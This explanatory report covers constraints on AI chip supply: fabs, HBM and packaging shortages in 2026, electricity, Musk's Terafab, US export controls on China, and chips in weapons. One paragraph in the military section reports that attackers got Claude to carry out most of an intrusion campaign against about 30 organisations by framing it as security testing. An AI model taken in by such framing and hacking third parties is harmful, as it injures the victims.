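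TSMC uses these machines to make the logic die, the unpackaged chip that does the accelerator's arithmetic. Its main rivals at this level are Samsung and Intel. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach volume production. TSMC already has staff, customers and a previous process to build on, so a company starting from nothing would probably take longer.

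The logic die needs memory fast enough to keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies, the ordinary working memory of computers, connected vertically through the silicon. HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator. According to *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026* (Jacobs, 2025), SK Hynix has more than half the market, Samsung just over a quarter, and Micron most of the rest. The 1990s had more than 20 significant memory makers, but repeated gluts drove most of them out of business, which gives new companies little reason to enter.

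Finally, TSMC mounts the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a slab of silicon that carries signals between them. It calls this method CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and nearly every major AI chip uses it. Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the large slab with small silicon bridges. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of TSMC's July earnings call, reports that packaging capacity was still short. It also reports that TSMC thought rival packaging would help it, because customers could then buy more of its wafers.

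The scarcest part sets the output of finished accelerators:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic dies, memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, packaging slots)

The main version of Nvidia's H100 uses one logic die and five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the industry could make a million logic dies, four million HBM stacks and 1.2 million packages, it would have enough memory for only 800,000 accelerators. Another logic fab would not raise that number until HBM production increased.

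### Testing the argument

The argument that fabrication limits AI has four steps:

1. The most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of computation.
2. Only leading-edge chips supply that much computation at a price developers can afford.
3. Very few factories make those chips.
4. A new factory takes years to build.

If all four are true, the supply of AI computing can grow only as fast as a few companies' past investments allow.

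Developers' budgets support the claim about computation. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown. These companies would be unlikely to spend so much if better programs could do the same job. Programs have become more efficient, but CNAS notes that demand for computation has grown faster than the savings. However, this evidence comes from companies that have to match each other's newest models and serve millions of customers, so it doesn't show how little computation an AI could use and still have large effects.

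The claim about leading-edge chips is too strong. In CSET's cost model, very old chips look impractical, but a 16 nm chip costs only 2.4 times as much as a 5 nm one over three years. Developers also keep using older accelerators. Epoch AI found that, for a typical leading chip, the last frontier model trained on it appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release.

Using accelerators one generation older doesn't avoid the shortage, because they need the same factories. Nvidia's H200 competes with its successors for TSMC wafers, HBM and packaging. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin.

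Huawei is the best test of a supply chain without TSMC, since US export controls cut it off. It accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. So a company can build large AI data centres without TSMC, but Huawei has not come close to the largest.

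CNAS says that TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. CNAS took the figure from a 2024 magazine article, so it is approximate, but Epoch AI also finds that nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC.

TSMC's dominance would matter less if AI companies could keep taking capacity from its other customers, as they did for years by outbidding phone makers, but little of that capacity is left. According to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026), high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21 per cent. If high-performance computing took over everything else TSMC makes, it would grow by a factor of 100 ÷ 68, or about 1.5. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so this would cover about five months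 of growth. The estimate is rough because revenue is only an approximate measure of wafer use, and better chips would extend the five months somewhat.

Building a fab takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. SK Hynix opened its M15X memory fab ahead of schedule in October 2025, after two years of construction, but was only moving in the first machines at that point, according to 아시아경제's *'슈퍼사이클' SK하이닉스 "HBM, 2027년까지 공급 부족"* (2025). UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that TSMC is adding a 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, which should reach volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing the machines, but volume production there starts in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN.

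Supply has still grown quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. TSMC converted 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and ran its 3 nm lines at or above planned capacity, partly by putting off maintenance. Better designs also helped. Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled.

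These figures may understate the improvement. Epoch AI also estimates the chips' capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this estimate, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic alone.

Fabrication therefore limits how fast the supply of AI chips can grow. The chips are scarce even though their supply has been doubling every nine months, because demand has grown faster. The limit applies only to new chips, and the millions of accelerators already in data centres will keep working however few fabs anyone builds.

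### The shortage of 2026

TSMC's 3 nm lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100 per cent by the end of the year. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. By the spring of 2026, customers had booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028, along with the whole output of an Arizona fab that was not yet under construction. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more wafers.

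Memory also ran short because making more HBM reduces the total amount of memory produced. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers, each of which yields one unit of ordinary memory. If it moves 20 of them to HBM, at 3.5 wafers per unit, it makes 80 units of ordinary memory and 5.7 of HBM. Total output falls by 14 per cent from the same number of wafers.

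This soon affected buyers of ordinary memory. The Korea Herald's *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* (2025) reports that the contract price of DRAM rose from $3.75 to $19.50 between January and November 2025. Analysts cited by CNAS expected higher memory prices to shrink the PC market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026. Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

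Rental prices for accelerators also rose. Computing hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as better chips replace it, but CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. The rental price of the newer B200 rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to over $5.04 in March.

H100 rental prices are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than they seem. The rent also covers a building, cooling and electricity, so a shortage of any of these would raise it too. Much of CNAS's other evidence is a table of statements by executives, who are also telling investors that demand for their products is strong. DRAM prices are more convincing because the buyer pays only for the chip.

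In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that management said in the autumn that demand for AI chips was still far above what the company could supply. In April Wei had said that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

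The outlook for memory is worse. CNews reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, that it can make in 2027, and that Samsung expects the shortage to deepen that year and last into 2028. Later types will have larger dies and more metal layers, so each wafer will yield fewer of them. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). One of its new plants, which will cost $13 billion, is not due to start operating before then.

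Low inventories support memory makers' predictions of shortages, though the makers have an interest in predicting them because worried customers sign long contracts. Kim (2026), in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix held less than ten days' stock in the third quarter. KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, expects memory to make up 40 per cent of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from 14 per cent in 2025.

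Estimates of the gap between HBM supply and demand are less reliable. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites a forecast that supply will cover about 60 per cent of demand by the end of 2027. He adds that manufacturers would need to raise annual output by about 12 per cent over the next two years to close the gap. Even two rises of 12 per cent would increase output by only about a quarter, whereas going from 60 to 100 per cent of demand takes an increase of two-thirds, so the two figures probably describe different markets. Demand also depends on price, since some companies that would buy more HBM today would not do so if it cost twice as much.

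### Electricity as the rival constraint

Many people in the industry thought electricity would run short before chips did, and for a while they were right. The tightest constraint has changed several times.

| Period | Usual constraint | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | TSMC had too little CoWoS capacity, which it has since expanded a great deal |
| 2024–2025 | Electricity for data centres | Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025 |
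| Early 2026 | Logic wafers and memory | OpenAI's executives named chips in February and memory in March |
| Autumn 2026 | Logic wafers and memory | TSMC's customers still wanted more than it could make, and Samsung had sold its 2027 HBM4 |

Electricity is another possible limit on AI hardware. An accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so the 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter need about 0.8 gigawatts before cooling, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chips' performance per watt has improved at about the same rate as their performance per dollar, so each dollar spent on AI chips still requires about as much power as before. Developers keep spending more, so total power use keeps rising despite the better efficiency.

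Wei disagreed in January 2026. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarizes him as saying that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years ahead, so TSMC's wafers were now the main bottleneck. By October TSMC had sent teams to the United States to inspect data-centre construction and power supplies. According to UDN, Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were ready. He has good reason to get this right, because customers without enough power for their chips would stop ordering them and leave TSMC with idle fabs. His answer covers the large cloud companies, though, and a smaller developer may still be short of power.

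A developer in a hurry also has more ways to get electricity than wafers. It can install its own generators, as xAI did for Colossus 2 with gas turbines in Mississippi. However, the civil-rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over the pollution in April 2026, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). But no comparable machine would let a developer make 3 nm wafers on site.

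An expected power shortage can also lead to a chip shortage. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips. Chipmakers see weak demand and build fewer fabs, so there are too few chips when the power becomes available. CNAS judges chips to be the tighter limit, but it includes the data centres that American companies build in allied countries. It thinks that if the United States stopped exporting chips to those countries, the supply of data centres with power might become the tighter limit again.

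### Why suppliers held back

ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and set off a surge of spending on AI. But TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. Since a fab takes years to build, those decisions largely caused the 2026 shortage.

Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled their chip orders, and by the time sales recovered, other customers had taken their place. To make sure they got enough, buyers then ordered the same chips from more than one supplier. Chipmakers expanded to meet these orders, but many of them disappeared once supply improved. Memory makers were still losing money in 2023 and 2024.

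Caution makes sense because a $20 billion fab loses about $4 billion of its value a year whether or not its chips sell. A chipmaker that builds too little loses some sales but keeps all its production lines busy. Wei has said that he is very nervous about whether AI demand is real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. As a hedge, TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less.

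Samsung began building a fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and stopped in September 2024 because too few companies wanted its chips. According to Mezha's *Samsung відновлює будівництво чипового заводу в США після контракту з Tesla* (2025), work resumed after Tesla signed a contract for 2 nm chips in July 2025. TSMC's lines were filling up while the Taylor fab stood unfinished, so customers evidently did not see the two companies' processes as interchangeable.

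Suppliers are now expanding fast, although shortages are very profitable and could tempt them not to hurry. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and the operating profit of Samsung's chip division rose about fifteenfold in a year. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that it is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, compared with four or five previously. Samsung plans to raise its investment by 62 per cent to $63 billion, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г* (2026).

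Long contracts have made this easier by moving some of the risk to the buyers. Samsung's agreements with ten large customers cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity, and SK Hynix has contracts for more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Fear of another bust persists. By late September 2026 shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen 38 per cent from their peaks in three months, although both companies were heading for record profits. Zavier Wong, a market analyst at the brokerage eToro, warned in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would soon suffer if their biggest buyers slowed their spending. He said this could happen if AI companies slowed the development of new models, as many people were then urging them to do.

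### Terafab

Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are planning their own chip complex, Terafab, in Grimes County, Texas, rather than relying on suppliers' willingness to expand. It would make logic chips and memory and package them on the same site. The chips would go into Tesla's cars and robots and into data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit. The stated cost and schedule have changed repeatedly.

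| Date in 2026 | Stated cost | Stated schedule |
|---|---|---|
| March | $20 billion | production in 2027 |
| May | $55 billion, or $119 billion with further phases | none |
| August | $16.8 billion for the first phase | none |
| November | $16.8 billion for the first phase | test chip in May or June 2027, volume production in the third quarter of 2028 |

The March figures come from Slashdot's *Elon Musk Announces $20B 'Terafab' Chip Plant in Texas* and describe a plant in Austin. The Grimes County site came later, and Austin kept a research fab. That fab would cost about $3 billion and produce perhaps a few thousand wafers a month, according to a Reuters report that Nenni reposted in *Elon Musk lays out Terafab AI chip project plan*. Texas announced the first phase in August, with 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant (Fox 26 Houston, *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip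 manufacturing plant in Texas*). The planned floor area of 9.3 million square metres is for the complete complex, which could have four phases (NTN24, *¿Qué es Terafab?*, 2026).

Work on the site has just begun. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites Dodge Construction Network data that list the first phase among projects started in October. But KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* gives 1 December as the start of the construction window and says county officials are still reviewing permits. The October date may refer to site preparation.

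The newest Terafab schedule, from *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), looks optimistic. Volume production would start less than two years after the construction window opened and before it closes at the end of 2028. SK Hynix, which has built many fabs, took two years just to get M15X ready for its first machines. SpaceX warned in its May filing that it might not meet its goals for Terafab on time, or at all.

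Terafab would also be small compared with Musk's ambitions. He wants it to produce enough chips each year to use a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power, 50 times his estimate of current world output. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimate that this much capacity would cost $5–13 trillion. If cost rises in proportion to output, the $119 billion for the full complex would pay for 9 to 24 gigawatts a year, and the first phase would provide 1.3 to 3.4. The full complex could then produce between about half of today's world output and slightly more than all of it, which would make Musk a major chipmaker but is a small fraction of a terawatt.

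Even if Musk's companies owned the factory, they would still depend on other firms. Tesla plans to use Intel's 14A process there, and Intel has joined the project. Musk's staff have asked Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research and other toolmakers for prices and delivery times, and the finest layers will need EUV machines from ASML. UDN reported in October that TSMC was also in talks with Terafab. Musk has since insisted that his own companies will build and run the plant, but he left open the possibility of TSMC leasing part of it.

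Terafab would give the companies building it first claim on its wafers, a big advantage when TSMC is turning customers away. Until it works, they have to buy chips like everyone else. Tesla's contract with Samsung has done more for chip supply so far, because it restarted the fab in Taylor, which should add capacity in 2027.

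## Does military AI need advanced chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China, expecting that China's military AI will be weaker without them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, gave the reasons in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). According to the bureau, China was using advanced computers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics. It was also using them in autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The rule restricted exports of AI chips, parts for supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips, and officials were to refuse most licence applications.

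These uses need very different amounts of computing, from a jammer that has to fit inside an aircraft to nuclear simulations on a computer that can fill a hall. The rule defines a supercomputer as a machine that peaks at 10^17 FLOP/s or more on 64-bit numbers and fits within about 1,200 cubic metres. The 0.13-micron Blue Gene/L simulated nuclear weapons at about 1/168 of that speed. Weapons design can therefore be done with less computing than the threshold, which makes more sense as an attempt to preserve a lead.

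### From 0.13 micron to 16 nanometres

In 2001 the dispute was about 0.18 and 0.13 micron. US officials were trying to keep Chinese fabs at least two generations behind the leading edge, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. With the leading edge at 0.13 micron, that meant holding them to 0.25 micron. No regulation mentioned this aim. The written threshold, on both the Commerce Department's list and that of the Wassenaar Arrangement (33 countries that coordinate export controls), was still 0.50 micron. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that two generations was the policy, although Commerce's own comments confirmed that it limited certain exports that way.

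The practice failed in any case. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a new company in Shanghai, was setting up a 0.18-micron fab, and experts told GAO that engineers could adjust some of China's newest production lines to 0.13 micron. Wang and Teng reported in *Wassenaar Arrangement slows growth in China’s semiconductor industry* that 30 countries had banned exports of 0.18-micron equipment to China. But GAO found that American, European and Japanese companies had all supplied machines for making chips less than two generations behind the state of the art. Over four years the US government reviewed licences worth nearly $1.6 billion and refused about 0.5 per cent of them by value. When it did refuse, a foreign competitor could take the order. In 1998 it stopped the American firm Emcore from selling a Chinese institute a machine that can make chips for missiles and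 satellites, and the German firm Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent.

The 2022 rules also cover many foreign goods made with American technology, so Chinese buyers can't simply switch to a German or Taiwanese supplier. Japan and the Netherlands added controls in 2023, and the Dutch had already kept ASML from selling China any EUV machines. The US rules fixed the new limit for logic chips at 16 or 14 nm instead of moving it as the most advanced chips improved. A few weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible.

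China had already passed the fixed limit. According to *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, in American Affairs, one goal of the limit was to keep Chinese firms from moving to non-planar transistors, such as those with upright fins. But SMIC had been selling 14 nm chips with fins since 2019.

For AI chips, the rules use a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

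Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. In 2023 the bureau replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

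| Date | Limit for China | Leading edge at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 2001, written | licences for tools finer than 0.50 micron | 0.13 micron |
| About 2001, in practice | two generations behind, or 0.25 micron | 0.13 micron |
| October 2022 | logic fabs at 16/14 nm or finer, and AI chips with a TPP of 4,800 and fast links | 5 nm, with 3 nm about to start |
| October 2023 | performance density replaces link speed | 3 nm |
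| January 2026 | case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 | 2 nm |
| November 2026 | licences for data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | 2 nm |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to apply to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and military users remain excluded.

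The November change tightened the export rules. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP of computing. A data centre that already has its chips also needs permission if it starts renting them out in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

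The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit of 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. Training GPT-4 in three months takes about 8,500 H100s, so 750 would need nearly three years. At 30 per cent of their peak, 750 H100s could run a 70-billion-parameter model at about 1.6 million tokens a second, enough for more than 100,000 conversations at once. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a large model, but it would hardly affect a military staff that wanted to use one and could rent chips through a company.

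### What China makes without EUV

SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with multiple patterning, the method other manufacturers used before EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) places SMIC's newest process in the 7 nm class and reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips on it in 2026. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts Huawei's total for the year at about 1.5 million AI chips, twice as many as in 2025. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admits it can't keep up with demand.

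Estimates of Huawei's chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of almost four. The Journal's figures imply about 750,000 chips, while Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Huawei's 910C contains two processor dies and an estimate of total shipments can include chips made from stockpiled dies.

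Many of those dies came from TSMC, through companies that hid who the customer was. Estimates range from about two million to 2.9 million dies, enough for a million or more 910Cs, so some of Huawei's output doesn't reflect what Chinese fabs can do. The United States responded in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which made foundries and packaging companies check their customers more closely. Since November 2026, these companies have also needed a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

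SMIC does not publish yields for these chips. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from a wafer than TSMC does on equivalent processes. For the 910C, Reuters reported a yield of about 20 per cent in November 2024, and the Financial Times reported nearly 40 per cent three months later.

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size usually given for Huawei's earlier AI chips. If all 1.5 million chips needed two such dies, Huawei would use 7,800 wafers a month at a yield of 40 per cent and 15,600 at 20 per cent. Chinese fabs made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, according to UDN, on production lines that phone processors also need. Huawei's AI chips would take about a quarter of that output at the higher yield and about half at the lower.

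High-bandwidth memory may be just as scarce. The United States has restricted exports of it since December 2024, a change that Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes as closing a potential loophole. Chinese memory makers were only beginning to produce their own.

Chinese chipmakers plan to make more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, up from 30,000 in 2025. That requires growth of about 76 per cent a year. More wafers alone would not make up for poor yields or missing memory, and the plan does not cover chip quality.

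Imports used to be China's main source of AI chips. Nvidia sold about a million H20s there in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The H20 was designed to stay within the 2023 export limits. In a 2025 CNAS report on chip smuggling, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The table converts these numbers into H100s by peak arithmetic speed. It counts every smuggled chip as an H100, which probably overstates their combined speed.

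| Source | Year | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales | 2024 | about 1 million | 150,000 |
| Smuggling, middle estimate | 2024 | 140,000 | up to 140,000 |
| Huawei's 950PR target | 2026 | 750,000 | 380,000 |

Smuggling may therefore have brought in almost as much arithmetic capacity as a million legally imported H20s, although this comparison understates the H20's ability to run models, which depends heavily on memory. Huawei's production target for the 950PR represents more capacity than both imports combined. The target is still small by world standards, since Broadcom shipped more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone than the number of 950PRs Huawei planned to make all year.

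UDN cites an estimate by Bernstein that China had 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. It also reports that Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which at that ratio would match about 40,000 of Nvidia's best. But DeepSeek and its rivals still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly to run them, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026).

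Few of those Nvidia chips now arrive through official channels. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* (2026) reports that customs disputes and American conditions blocked H200 deliveries even after Washington granted licences, while Beijing told Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. According to UDN, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. Nvidia puts its share of the Chinese market at zero, a figure that almost certainly excludes smuggled or rented chips.

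### Chips in weapons and in data centres

Most weapons don't need anything like an H100. GAO found that the avionics of the F-22, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, relied on an Intel i960MX processor with 0.8-micron features. China could already make chips at least four generations more advanced. The F-22 was more capable than any Chinese aircraft of the time because of its engines, radar, shape and software, and because its makers could get them to work together. Defence experts told GAO that Chinese industry was weak at this kind of integration.

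Drones that recognise targets need more computing, but not much more. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published the parts list of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and choose targets on its own. The drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots, on a Chinese circuit board. Samsung makes the Orin's processor at 8 nm. The fastest version has a TPP of about 1,100, far below the limit for exports to China. American sanctions forbid sales to Russia, but each drone needs only one module, and shops sell them to hobbyists and robot makers all over the world.

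A 0.13-micron chip could probably detect objects in a drone's video. YOLOv5n, a small, freely available program for finding objects in pictures, takes about 4.5 billion FLOP per image, or 135 billion a second for video at 30 images a second. By the earlier estimate, matching an H100 takes about 880 square centimetres of 0.13-micron silicon, so each square centimetre provides roughly 1.1 trillion FLOP/s. A one-square-centimetre chip running at 30 per cent of its peak would provide about 330 billion FLOP/s, more than twice what the video needs. It would draw perhaps 17 to 32 watts, which a small aircraft can supply. Nobody seems to have built such a chip, and the estimate depends on a good design, but it suggests that a country with one old fab could make its own vision chips for drones.

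Large language models depend more on advanced chips. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, installed OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado and then moved the machine to a classified network. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper processors, each with an H100-generation GPU made on a 5 nm-class process. The laboratory said it would use the models for work that includes nuclear security and cybersecurity. OpenAI had already trained them elsewhere on far more chips.

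An attacker may not need to own any advanced chips. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The attackers got the model to help by presenting the work as legitimate security tests. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing misuse. The attackers used advanced American chips through an account, which Anthropic could close once it noticed the misuse.

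Military purchases can also be tiny. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 individual AI chips, nearly all of them American designs, in 24 contracts from public Chinese military purchasing records for 2020. Secret contracts must have covered many more. Still, a buyer who wants a few dozen chips can get them from a reseller, because export controls don't stop every small shipment.

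### Whether withholding chips helps

Supporters of the controls accept that old chips can guide a missile, but they worry about how much computing a country has. A country with seven times as much computing can read more intercepted messages, search more software for weaknesses and test more plans in the same time. It can also train its own models, so no foreign company can cut off its access. Phenicie writes in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* that developing frontier AI takes tens of thousands of chips, a number that is still growing, and that orders that large are hard to smuggle. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* explains that the United States and a few allies can withhold advanced chips because they are the only producers of the chips and of much of what goes into them.

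Some of the best evidence for this view comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who is well placed to know because he has to find chips for his own company. According to UDN, he told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that their only real problem was that fabs could not make enough of them. He expected that to remain the main constraint from 2026 to 2028.

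Critics argue that the export controls do not affect most weapons and that they strengthen China's chip industry. Until recently, Nvidia supplied the great majority of the AI chips in Chinese cloud data centres. Huawei now expects $12 billion in revenue from its AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with large orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei can use that money to develop better chips, and engineers at those three companies have a reason to make their programs work on Huawei's chips.

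The controls left a large group of Chinese customers unable to count on getting the better chips, but they did not create China's ambition to make its own. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the national plan for a world-leading chip industry to 2014, and GAO had already recorded the goal of self-sufficiency in 2002. Because Beijing now also discourages purchases of the H200, lifting the American controls would probably not bring those customers back to Nvidia.

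The effect of the controls therefore depends largely on timing. Liang expects the shortage of production capacity to ease in about five years. Analysts cited by UDN think China will need at least ten years to catch up with today's EUV machines, and the most pessimistic say 50. If frontier models start to decide military contests before 2030, the controls will have held China back when it mattered most. If that happens a decade later, China may by then have a chip industry that was funded partly in response to the controls. Cheap drones with a single small processor are already changing the results of battles in Ukraine, but nobody has yet shown in public that a data centre full of advanced chips has done so.

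## Running and training AI on ordinary hardware

In 2025 a gaming PC could run a language model about as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier, but it could not have trained that model. The main limit on running a model is memory, because the model has to fit in the machine. Training takes far more arithmetic than one machine can do in a useful time, and splitting the work among many machines means sending huge amounts of data between them.

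### Running a model on one graphics card

Modern graphics cards have the same bottleneck as the PowerBook G4 in Rossignol's experiment, which had to read the whole model from memory for every token. When a card serves one user, its top speed is roughly

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

Nvidia's RTX 5090, its fastest gaming card of 2025, has 32 GB of memory and can read that memory at about 1.8 terabytes a second. With a 16 GB model, it can generate at most about 110 tokens a second (1,800 GB/s ÷ 16 GB), many times faster than anyone reads. Real programs run somewhat slower.

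The card's arithmetic units are mostly idle at that speed. If the 16 GB model has 32 billion parameters, each token takes about 64 billion FLOP, so 110 tokens a second take about 7 trillion FLOP/s. The card peaks at about 210 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so it uses about 3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

The table applies the formula to four machines, using the manufacturers' figures for bandwidth. All the models use 4-bit numbers.

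| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Model | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop without a graphics card | about 100 GB/s | 8 billion parameters, 4 GB | 25 tokens/s |
| RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card from 2021 | 360 GB/s | 8 billion parameters, 4 GB | 90 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | 1,800 GB/s | 32 billion parameters, 16 GB | 110 tokens/s |
| H100 accelerator | 3,350 GB/s | 70 billion parameters, 35 GB | 96 tokens/s |

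Compression makes these models small enough to fit. Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB. At 4 bits it would take up 16 GB. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software has to round. It divides the parameters into small groups, often of 32, and stores one scale for each group. If a group's scale is 0.1, a parameter of 0.23 is stored as 2 and read back as 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. The scales add about half a bit per parameter, so the actual file is about an eighth larger, or about 18 GB.

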